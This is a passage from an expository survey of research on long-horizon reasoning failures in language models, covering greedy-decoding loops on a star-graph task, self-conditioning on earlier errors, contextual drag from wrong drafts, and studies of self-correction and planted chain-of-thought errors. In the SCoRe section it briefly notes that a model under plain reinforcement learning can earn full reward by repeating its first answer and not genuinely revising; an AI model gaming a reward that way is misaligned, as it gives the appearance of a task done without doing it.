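A model can also loop by repeating a faulty line of reasoning. In another problem, the same student model had to count the arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 that form a number divisible by 22. It made a mistake in the test for divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, and started again. The model detected the contradiction, but greedy decoding led it back to the same mistake and the same contradiction several times.

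### The star-graph task

To study the causes of loops, Pipis and colleagues used an artificial task in which they knew exactly what a perfect model would do. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan introduced the basic version in 2024. It uses a star graph, a central point with several separate paths leading away from it. The model is given the connections in shuffled order, along with a starting point at the centre and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the points on the way to the goal.

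Only the first step, from the centre, is hard, because the model has to work out which path ends at the goal before it has written any of that path. After that, each point has just one connection leading outwards, so the model can look up the next point in the list. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that networks trained to predict the next token learned the easy steps quickly but never learned to choose the first one. With five paths, they were right about 20% of the time. The networks were large enough to represent the correct solution, but training did not find it. They usually went wrong at the first choice, so the failure did not build up over the length of the answer.

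Pipis and colleagues added a separate start point before the centre and trained networks on walks that, at each point, moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. Returning to the start stands for an easy but unproductive step in a chain of thought, such as restating a known fact.

Their Proposition 3.1 explains why this can cause a loop. Suppose there are n equally common situations. In the training text, each situation is followed by its own correct action with probability 1 − p, and by an easy action shared by all the situations with probability p. A learner that cannot tell the situations apart can only learn how often each action occurs overall, so it gives the easy action probability p and each correct action probability (1 − p)/n.

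With p = 0.3 and five paths, the learner assigns a probability of 30% to going back and 0.7/5 = 14% to each path. The training walk moved forward more than twice as often as it went back, but going back is the most probable single action. Greedy decoding therefore chooses it every time, and the walk alternates between the start and the centre forever. With only two paths, each would get 35% and greedy decoding would move forward, but with three or more it loops.

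The next table applies the temperature formula to this simple learner. The last column assumes that a wrong path eventually leads back to the start, so the learner can try again.

| Temperature | Goes back | Takes the right path | Takes a wrong path | Average visits to the centre until it takes the right path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | Never |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 8% | 50 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 42% | 10 |
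| 1 | 30% | 14% | 56% | 7 |
| 2 | 23% | 15% | 62% | 6 |

Raising the temperature breaks the loop, but at every temperature above zero the learner is still four times as likely to take a wrong path as the right one. A perfect learner with greedy decoding would take the right path on its first visit.

Real networks can use the whole text instead of just the current point, so Pipis and colleagues trained one with 85 million parameters to see whether it would loop too. With five long paths to choose from, greedy decoding reached the goal only 5% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from choosing a path at random. Higher temperatures raised accuracy to about 20% but no further, because the training walks contained no examples of trying a different path.

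The researchers then trained a network on walks that sometimes explored wrong paths. At temperature 1, this network reached the goal 72% of the time, while a perfect learner nearly always succeeded within the same length limit. The network's answers averaged 67 tokens, and the perfect learner's averaged 25. When the paths were shorter and the first step was easier to learn, the network hardly looped at any temperature and was almost always right.

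### Making the same choice again

Networks can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the task, the training walks chose among the five paths at random, followed the chosen path to its end, and returned to the start if the goal wasn't there. The ideal network gives each path a probability of 20% at the centre, but a trained network might give one path slightly more and another slightly less. These errors would do little harm if they changed from visit to visit, but the network tended to favour the same paths each time.

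Under greedy decoding, the model visited its most-used path almost 12 times on average and reached the goal in 44% of tests. At the higher temperatures that Pipis and colleagues tried, it visited its most-used path about twice and reached the goal about 99% of the time.

Copying its earlier choices can't fully explain why the network's preferences persist. The researchers looked at the second most probable token on each visit to the centre. Greedy decoding never selects this token, so the network had no earlier choice to copy, but the token still stayed the same from one visit to the next 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the top choice. Pipis and colleagues call these errors temporally correlated.

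In this version, randomness helps by making up for the lack of a record of which paths the network has already tried. Random choices need five attempts on average to find the right path among five, whereas a search that never repeats a path needs three. The researchers changed the training walks to favour unvisited paths, and the retrained network succeeded every time under greedy decoding without repeating a path.

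A loop can also strengthen itself. In traces from real models, the probability of continuing the repetition rises as the repeated text accumulates. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the star-graph task by making one training example in 1,000 an endless loop. The network's first choices did not change noticeably, but after several repetitions its probability of going back rose towards 100%.

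They call temperature a "stopgap" because it makes the model try other options without correcting what it learned. How well this works depends on the size of the errors. With the small, correlated errors, the network's answers at temperature 1 were as short as the walks it had learned from. With the hard first step, they were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. Real student models also wrote longer chains than their teachers at high temperature, even when they no longer looped. The link to real models is still partly conjecture because nobody can list every possible next step in a real mathematical argument and say which ones make progress.

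If the random draw caused loops, removing it should make them rarer, but it makes them more common, which counts against the thesis about drift. Loops come mainly from bias in the model's probabilities, and the random draw helps the model escape them. Random draws can still cause errors. Llama-3.1-8B's sudden losses in Ko and colleagues' experiment often came from improbable tokens, and at very high temperatures the star-graph networks sometimes chose connections that did not exist. Lowering the temperature reduces the risk of these unlikely mistakes but makes likely mistakes harder to escape.

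### Is randomness worth keeping?

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that a language model's abilities lie in its whole distribution of answers, and that a single fixed answer hides both its strengths and its failures. In safety testing, for example, if a model gives a harmful answer to some request once in 1,000 tries, a single greedy run will probably not show it. A tester who samples 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once.

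Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means exactly the same output every time. Distributional reproducibility means the frequencies of different answers stay the same, though individual answers may vary. Semantic stability means the meaning stays the same even if the words change. They consider the last two more important for most uses, but accept that exact repetition is valuable for debugging, for checking that a software update hasn't changed a model's behaviour, and for some reinforcement learning.

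Their experimental case for randomness is less convincing. They tested 17 models on four standard language tasks and on reworded versions of the same questions. To measure robustness, they divided accuracy on the reworded questions by accuracy on the originals. For Claude, this ratio was between 0.79 and 0.82 with greedy decoding and between 0.85 and 0.91 with random sampling. But the greedy result came from one answer per question, while the random result was a majority vote among ten, so the vote may account for the improvement. A fairer test would compare one greedy answer with one randomly sampled answer. Voting also removes much of the randomness, because with enough samples it nearly always picks the model's most common answer.

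Thinking Machines Lab treats different outputs from identical requests as a fault to fix. A practical reason comes from reinforcement learning, where one program usually generates the model's reasoning chains and another calculates how to adjust its parameters. The two programs round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. The training procedure then treats chains from one version of the model as if they came from another.

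In the Lab's experiment, the reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this mismatch. Training went smoothly when the two programs produced exactly the same numbers, and also when they didn't but a standard statistical correction was applied.

Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate the random draw from the rounding. Batch-invariant kernels keep the probabilities the same between runs, and recording the seed makes the draws repeatable. A researcher can then sample 1,000 different answers at temperature 1 and reproduce each of them exactly, which provides both the variety that Joshi and colleagues want and the repeatability that the Lab wants. Differences caused by server load are harder to defend as a source of variety, because users can neither control nor repeat them.

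A repeatable answer can still be wrong, however. Half of Akimitsu's problem versions included an irrelevant passage, which reduced accuracy by 12 percentage points but barely changed average consistency. Models with no reasoning mode even became slightly more consistent, because they repeated the same wrong answer more often.

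## Do early mistakes breed later ones?

An early mistake can spoil the rest of a chain in two ways. First, later steps may use the wrong result. In the pen example, a model that rounds the price to 67p will get £8.04 for twelve pens even if it multiplies correctly. Second, the mistake might make the model more likely to make others, such as getting the multiplication wrong too. This is called self-conditioning, and it would make the error rate rise as mistakes accumulate in the text.

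### Keeping a running sum

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested for self-conditioning with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the result. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct total is 88 after "alarm" and 57 after "coach".

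The models had to answer without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest got almost every first turn right. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven, was more likely than not to make an error within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the chance of an error-free run would not have fallen to 50% until about turn 69, so Qwen3-32B must have averaged about 95.5% or less. Models made almost no errors when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, but they did make errors when they had to do both while carrying a total from turn to turn.

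Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an inherited error did not count twice. The decline could still come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it.

To separate the effect of length from that of earlier mistakes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at turn 1, which points to length. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, and this extra loss is the self-conditioning effect.

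Larger models were much more accurate over many turns. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct. But planted errors still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a list of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains good examples.

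Random sampling explains little of this. The main trends were the same at temperature zero. Majority voting on each turn, with about as many tokens as a chain of thought would have used, improved Gemma3-12B's results only slightly. If its mistakes had been random and independent, voting should have removed most of them.

However, self-conditioning can't be the reason that Qwen3-32B fell below 50% so early. That figure counts only runs with no mistakes at all, and before the first mistake a model has no errors of its own to condition on. An invented example shows the difference:

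| | Without self-conditioning | With self-conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate before the first mistake | 1% | 1% |
| Error rate after the first mistake | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of no mistakes in 100 turns | 37% | 37% |
| Average number of mistakes in 100 turns | 1 | 4.3 |

Self-conditioning therefore does most harm in tasks that could survive a mistake or two, because it gives the model more to repair.

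Sinha and colleagues also looked for this effect in annotated failures of AI agents by searching for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). However, an agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to try.

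### Inherited mistakes and new ones

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a 400-entry ledger, again without reasoning and at temperature zero. For each entry, the model had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers, and say whether it had seen the entry's code before. The counter was never wrong in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps.

Serval then altered one of the model's own lines so that the counter was ten too high. In all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. Every later line was therefore wrong, but the model made no new mistakes. Each of those lines would count as correct by Sinha and colleagues' measure, because the model did add one each time. When an exact reminder of the count preceded every message, all 20 runs recovered within two steps.

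An error rate can also rise because the later steps are harder. In the unaltered ledger, errors in recognising repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. But when a code had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. The increase came from repeats of codes last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could only occur late in the ledger, and from new codes that the model wrongly reported as repeats.

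A task gives a cleaner test when its correct answers don't depend on earlier output. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, asked models to replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, and C with G), so the right letter at each position depends only on the input. They corrupted correct letters in a model's output, or fixed wrong ones, and had the model write the next letter again.

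Corrupting the earlier letters lowered accuracy, and correcting them raised it by less. Errors across the whole output had about twice the effect of errors in the last ten letters. Longer outputs were also less accurate, but 95% of that decline came within the first 67 letters, which a steady loss per token would not easily explain.

This is good evidence that bad text causes new errors, although the model may not be imitating earlier mistakes. It might keep track of its position in a DNA sequence by comparing what it has written with the input, in which case corrupted letters would make it lose its place.

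### What changes when the model reasons

Sinha and colleagues repeated the running-sum test on Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter how many errors the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

They offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may train a model to favor getting the right answer over continuing the text plausibly. Or the model may benefit because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn starts fresh. The models' reasoning chains did not refer back to their earlier answers and didn't need to, because all the words from earlier turns were still in the conversation and the model could add them up again.

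Writing out the steps did not stop Gemma3 models from self-conditioning when the worked steps in their history contained errors. Telling models to check their previous total before continuing did not fully solve the problem either. The Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checks made them reach their text length limit sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

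Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. The researchers looked for the longest list of words each model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. The last column below uses the earlier horizon formula, which assumes a constant error rate and no recovery.

| Model, with reasoning | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
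|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 steps | 0.010% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 steps | 0.052% |
| Grok 4 | 384 steps | 0.058% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 steps | 0.19% |

These lengths are approximate because the researchers used only 20 to 50 examples for each frontier model. All four models date from 2025. A network could in theory add a list in parallel instead of step by step, so Sinha and colleagues also tried multiplying a series of small matrices, which is harder to do in parallel. Reasoning again made a large difference.

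Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, used a task that leaves even less room for error, because one wrong digit anywhere makes the result wrong. They had the open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a fixed-length code. Ordinary software did the arithmetic, but the model had to call it 196 times in the right order and carry four large numbers from call to call.

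With one provider, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of the codes were correct. That 62% success rate corresponds to an accuracy of 99.75% per call. Another 71 runs stopped early, got stuck or were abandoned by the researchers, so the overall success rate was 20%. In the runs that gave a wrong code, the model typically passed on a wrong number, and that error carried into every later result.

Success collapsed here when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context. Removing that reasoning may protect a model that can easily rebuild its total, but it can harm one that relies on what it wrote earlier.

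### Reading a wrong solution

Reasoning models are less resistant when the text contains a complete wrong solution to the problem they are solving. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (*Contextual Drag*, 2026) gave models one or two wrong drafts and told them to check each draft before solving the problem. The table shows accuracy on 21 problems from HMMT 2025, a student mathematics competition.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
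|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 41.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 24.7% |

Qwen3-32B belongs to the family that resisted errors in the running-sum test. But the history in that test held only short answers to earlier turns, while a draft contains a whole line of argument to follow. In a number puzzle where the researchers could compare the structure of solutions, the models' new attempts resembled the wrong draft more than their usual attempts did. Most models' scores still fell substantially when the models were told in the prompt that the draft was wrong, so failing to notice the error is only part of the problem.

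The small losses for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro may understate how much their own mistakes would affect them. The drafts came from weaker open models, and a stronger model may reject those models' errors more easily than its own.

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, found larger effects in GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They made up conversations in which the model had already given a wrong answer and the user simply asked the question again. Accuracy fell by an average of 37% on 43 geometry problems. On programming problems, it fell by 36% when the conversation contained five earlier mistakes.

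Nam and colleagues also tested seven small open models on difficult science questions with four options. They picked a wrong option at random and presented it ten times as the model's previous answer. Between 75% and 99% of the models' wrong answers then matched the planted one. The models' answers also became much more uniform. Over 50 attempts per question, the average entropy of Gemma2-9B's answers fell from 0.86 bits to zero, meaning it gave the same answer to a given question every time.

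Planted text can therefore turn variance into bias. Before the answer was planted, Gemma2-9B gave different answers on different runs, so averaging or voting could have helped. Afterwards, generating more answers in the same conversation would only have produced the same answer again.

### Collapse, false starts and abandoned ideas

Experiments that plant an error show what it can cause, but not how often chains of reasoning fail that way naturally. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined naturally occurring failures in six Qwen models that had not been trained for long reasoning. They collected 4,800 samples per model, eight for each of 600 mathematics problems, and had GPT-5 look for five kinds of collapse: incoherence, spirals of invented facts, repetition, drifting off topic, and endless loops.

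GPT-5 found collapse in 50–83% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the problem set, with much higher rates on harder problems. Kim and colleagues say that the dominant pattern is "silent divergence", in which each step follows smoothly from the last while the chain moves away from the right answer, with no contradiction that might prompt the model to go back. This pattern fits the idea of drift well, though repetition and incoherence are not silent.

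These rates depend on GPT-5's judgement of what counts as collapse. They also cover only wrong answers, so they don't show how often a chain with the same symptoms reaches the right answer. The rise with difficulty suggests that lack of ability is a large part of the cause, because a model that doesn't know how to continue may start to repeat itself or invent facts. It can't be the whole cause, since some failed chains reached the right answer after a brief expression of doubt. Chance also played a part, because some recovered when the model resumed from an earlier point without the doubt. Fewer recovered without the doubt than with it, and almost none did when the model resumed near the end.

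The spirals of invented facts resemble a failure that Zhang, Press and colleagues described in 2023 as snowballing hallucinations. A model gives a wrong answer in its first words and then makes further false claims to support it. It can often identify those claims as false when asked about them separately, so the further errors come mainly from conditioning on the first answer rather than from missing knowledge.

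Committing to an answer too early can also derail a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes experiments in which a simulated user reveals an instruction piece by piece instead of all at once. In a test with 31 instructions, splitting each instruction into just two pieces made two models much less reliable, though their aptitude, meaning how well they did on their best runs, fell only slightly. Nam and colleagues, who discuss this work, explain that models often answer before they have all the information and then fail to recover from that answer, even after the last turn supplies the rest.

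Lack of ability can't be the main reason, because the best runs were almost as good as before. The wide gap between good and bad runs suggests that chance helps determine which conversations start with a bad guess. The model then keeps the guess because its later output is conditioned on it.

Models can also fail by giving up an idea too soon, which researchers call underthinking. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 switched between lines of reasoning much more often in wrong answers than in right ones, and often abandoned promising approaches. They typically marked the switch with a word such as "alternatively". *SmartSwitch* (2025) also found that underthinking was associated with wrong answers, and that it was more common on harder problems.

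Bad text is a less likely cause here, since the abandoned idea may have been correct. A model might switch ideas because it lacks the ability to continue, or because training taught it to switch too readily. Chance could also contribute, since words that redirect an argument often appear where the model is uncertain about the next token. Comparing right and wrong answers can't separate these causes. Frequent switching may even be a sensible response to being stuck, which would make it a symptom of failure rather than a cause.

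### Training models to drift less

*StaRPO* tries to reduce drift by rewarding chains that move steadily towards an answer. It divides a chain into K steps and averages the network's internal values over each step to get a vector, hₖ. The change from one step to the next is Δhₖ = hₖ − hₖ₋₁. Two measures then describe the path:

local consistency = average of cos(Δhₖ, Δhₖ₋₁)

path efficiency = ‖h_K − h₁‖ / Σₖ ‖hₖ − hₖ₋₁‖

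Local consistency is high when successive changes point in similar directions. Path efficiency is the straight-line distance from start to finish divided by the distance travelled, so it is 1 for a straight path and close to 0 for a loop. During reinforcement learning, the model receives a weighted bonus for both measures as well as a reward for a correct answer.

The table gives average results for two small Qwen2.5 models on four sets of mathematics and science problems. GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning method, which here rewards only the final answer.

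| | Before training | GRPO | StaRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model: correct answers | 31.5% | 41.1% | 45.3% |
| 1.5B model: chains with no detected logical error | 29.1% | 38.7% | 44.9% |
| 7B model: correct answers | 45.5% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| 7B model: chains with no detected logical error | 44.4% | 53.1% | 57.4% |

Most of the improvement in correct answers came from ordinary reinforcement learning. CPPO, another variant of GRPO, came within one percentage point of StaRPO on correct answers but left more logical errors in the chains. On AIME 2024, the hardest competition in the set, StaRPO solved no more of the 30 problems than GRPO with the 1.5B model and one more with the 7B model.

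The bonus could also discourage a model from correcting its mistakes. Suppose a chain's progress lies along a line. A path through 0, 1, 2 and 3 has a path efficiency of 1 and a local consistency of 1. If the model steps back to fix a mistake, so that the path runs 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, its efficiency drops to 0.6 and its consistency to 0. A chain that goes straight to a wrong answer gets the full bonus, although it misses the reward for being correct.

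Nam and colleagues added wrong earlier answers to the prompts during reinforcement learning, while still rewarding correct final answers. When tests included such mistakes, these models were on average 43% more accurate than models trained without wrong answers in their prompts. The gains varied widely, and Qwen3-4B did not improve on the logical reasoning tests. The models also did not reliably get better at correcting themselves over several attempts, perhaps because a model can ignore a wrong answer and still be unable to find the right one.

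Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples to check a draft, reuse its answer if it was right, and start again if it was wrong. On selected AIME 2024 problems with a wrong draft, accuracy rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, compared with 51.9% when the original model saw no draft. On AIME 2025 it rose only from 18.8% to 20.7%. The model also became worse at using correct drafts after training.

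## Can a model bring itself back on course?

In the recovery model, the success rate of long chains depends on how readily a language model repairs its mistakes, so we need to know how often real models do this. Researchers first tried asking models to check their own answers, and the results were discouraging.

### Asking a model to check its answer

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) prompted the model three times in a row, first to answer a question, then to review its answer for problems, and finally to answer again in light of the review. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

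| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | With an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Reviewing lowered every score unless the experimenters used an answer key. With the key, they stopped as soon as the answer was right, so the model never had a chance to change a correct answer. Earlier papers had reported large gains from this procedure, but a model needs little reasoning to benefit from it. On CommonSenseQA, where each question has five options, GPT-3.5 would have raised its score from 75.8% to 87.9% in two rounds by guessing among the options it had not yet tried.

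Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. Other review prompts did no better.

### What makes a test fair

Experimenters can also help a model without meaning to, by explaining the task more fully in the review prompt than in the first prompt. This happened in a task where the model had to write a text using a list of given words. With the original prompts, reviewing raised the score from 53% to 61%. When Huang and colleagues put clear instructions in the first prompt, the first answer scored 82%, and reviewing lowered the score to 75%.

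A second attempt also takes more computation. Having several copies of a model criticise one another's answers raised accuracy on GSM8K from 77% to 83%, with nine responses per question. A majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted the earlier experiments by such problems in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They call an experiment unrealistic if it uses the right answers, and unfair if the first answer is worse than the model could have given with the same information. A fair test of a model's ability to correct itself uses the same model and information throughout, starts from the model's best first answer, and never reveals whether that answer is right. To show that self-correction is worth using, the experiment must also compare it with strong alternatives, ideally with the same amount of computation for each.

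By these standards, Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence up to May 2024 that prompting alone lets models correct themselves on general tasks. Prompting did work on some tasks unusually suited to self-correction, such as those where the model can check parts of the answer separately. Reliable outside feedback and large-scale training also helped. The main difficulty was producing good feedback, not using it to improve the answer.

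### Training a model to revise

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first tried training Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of successful revisions. This barely helped. The model learned to leave its first answer almost unchanged, and the mistakes in the examples differed from those it made after training. Ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts didn't teach the model to revise either, because a model can earn the same reward by giving its best answer first and then repeating it.

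Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards a correct second attempt while penalising any change in how the model writes its first. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. The bonus is α for correcting a wrong answer, −α for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and zero for repeating an answer. The table shows results on 500 problems from MATH.

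| | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2% |

SCoRe training changed the effect of revision on accuracy from a loss of 11.2 percentage points to a gain of 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. On its second attempt, the SCoRe model scored less than three points higher than a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to give a single answer, which scored 61.8% on its first attempt.

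The more accurate a model is, the smaller the share of right answers it can change to wrong ones before revision lowers its score. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly and revision fixes half its errors, its score falls if revision also makes more than 2.6% of its right answers wrong.

### Backtracking without being asked

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, made a different kind of self-correction famous. Reasoning models like R1 sometimes stop partway through a chain of reasoning, write something like "Wait, let's re-evaluate", and try another approach. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains this behaviour more explicitly, by letting each step be a normal step, a signal that the previous step was wrong, or a corrected version of the wrong step.

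Kim and colleagues used GPT-5 to find reasoning chains in which a model took a wrong path, recognised the error, and still reached the right answer. In each of six ordinary Qwen models, GPT-5 found between 10 and 44 such chains in 4,800 outputs, or less than 1%. Kim and colleagues also report how many wrong answers five of these models gave. If every wrong answer came from a chain that went off course, those five models corrected only 0.4% to 1.8% of their off-course chains. Four reasoning models each produced between 622 and 755 corrected chains, or 13–16% of their outputs if they also wrote 4,800 each.

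Most corrections followed an obvious sign of trouble, such as a negative length or a contradiction, but in the reasoning models 22–35% began with just a doubt. In a separate sample, only about 24% of such doubts came when the reasoning was actually on a wrong path.

A false alarm may do no harm if the model checks its work and keeps the answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) finds that over 90% of the reflections in eight reasoning models confirmed an existing answer instead of correcting it. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

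### The self-correction blind spot

An ordinary model might leave an error in place because it doesn't know better, or because it doesn't use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by putting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. For example, the user might say that 1 + 1 is 3, or the experimenter might make the model's reply begin that way. Tsui then compared how often the model reached the right answer:

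blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 20% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 75%. The average for 14 ordinary models at temperature zero was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. The next table shows the share of planted errors that some of these models recovered from.

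| Ordinary model / reasoning model | Ordinary | Ordinary with "Wait" | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 57% | 90% | 91% |
| Phi-4 / Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 33% | 70% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off / on | 5% | 79% | 89% |

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The typical example in datasets for ordinary models contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training an ordinary Llama model on just 5,306 reasoning chains reduced its blind spot by 76%.

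"Wait" counts as outside structure when an experimenter adds it, but it gives no information about what the mistake is.

The blind spot explains much less about mistakes models make naturally. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as someone else's. The models corrected only 4–11%. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, or something else may have stopped them from using it.

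### Recovering from a planted step

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, planted disruptions in the chains of nine open reasoning models. These included wrong steps, false facts, random characters, and the start of a chain about another subject. After each disruption, they generated eight continuations and counted the model as robust if at least five reached the right answer.

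Most models nearly always passed. When the disruption came 30% of the way through the chain, QwQ-32B passed in 99% of cases and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, passed in 65%. When QwQ took over the small model's disrupted chains, it passed in 97% of cases, but when the small model took over QwQ's, it passed in only 67%. So recovery depended much more on which model continued the chain than on which model started it.

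The models expressed doubt more often right after a disruption, then returned to their normal level within about five sentences. When von Recum and colleagues reworded the earlier steps to sound more assertive without changing their content, the models expressed less doubt and their accuracy fell.

The test used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so these results show what reasoning models can do on problems they are able to solve. A planted step may also be easier to reject than a model's own mistake or the complete wrong drafts in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

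### Does a doubt have to be written down?

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding a phrase such as "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right" corrected about 15% of failed reasoning chains. The experiment included only failed chains, so it could not show how often the same phrase would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

They argue that doubt helps because a model can act on its uncertainty only by putting it into words. They call unstated uncertainty "informationally inert" because, in their view, each new token depends on the text so far and not on the network's internal state. But the network computes that state from the text, and attention can read the state at later steps, so a doubt can affect later words without appearing in the text.

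The mathematics has the same problem. Let s be the text, Z the model's internal assessment of its progress, and Y the right answer. Kim and colleagues allow Z to carry information about Y beyond what s contains. If the network computes Z from s, it can't:

I(Y; Z | s) = 0

A written doubt gives an ideal reader no new information about the answer either, because the model produced it from the same text plus a random draw. But writing it down can still help a real network. Each layer can use only what the layers below it computed at earlier positions, so a doubt that forms in the last layer can reach later steps only through the chosen token. Writing the doubt down feeds it back into the first layer, so every layer can process it.

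Kim and colleagues also prove that occasional doubts eventually remove all uncertainty about the answer, but the proof assumes that every doubt removes at least a fixed amount of uncertainty. The model can also become certain of a wrong answer.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found direct evidence that a model can correct an error without writing the correction in its chain. They planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the chains of four reasoning models. With three distilled versions of R1, in 55% to 78% of the GSM8K chains, the error carried through to a wrong conclusion but the model still gave the right final answer. In one case, the chain concluded $20 but the model correctly answered $18. This still happened when the researchers hid the question, so the models were not simply ignoring the chain and solving the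 problem again.

Phan and colleagues then compared the models' internal values in these runs with those in normal runs and calculated the average difference. Adding this difference to the internal values made the models better at detecting errors, and subtracting it made them worse.

Silent repairs were rare when no errors were planted. They occurred in at most 1.9% of problems, and in 0% to 11% of the chains that had reached a wrong conclusion, depending on the model and test.

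Writing doubts down seems to help, but how much is unclear. When Kim and colleagues blocked nine words such as "wait" and "maybe", two reasoning models' scores fell by around 10%. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 800 of its own correct solutions, written without doubts, and its score on AIME 2024 fell from 80% to 43%. However, 80% was the original model's best result across three decoding settings. At temperature zero, the setting they mainly used for such scores, the original model got 50%. If they also tested the retrained model at temperature zero, the drop was only two problems out of 30.

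### Are "aha" moments real?

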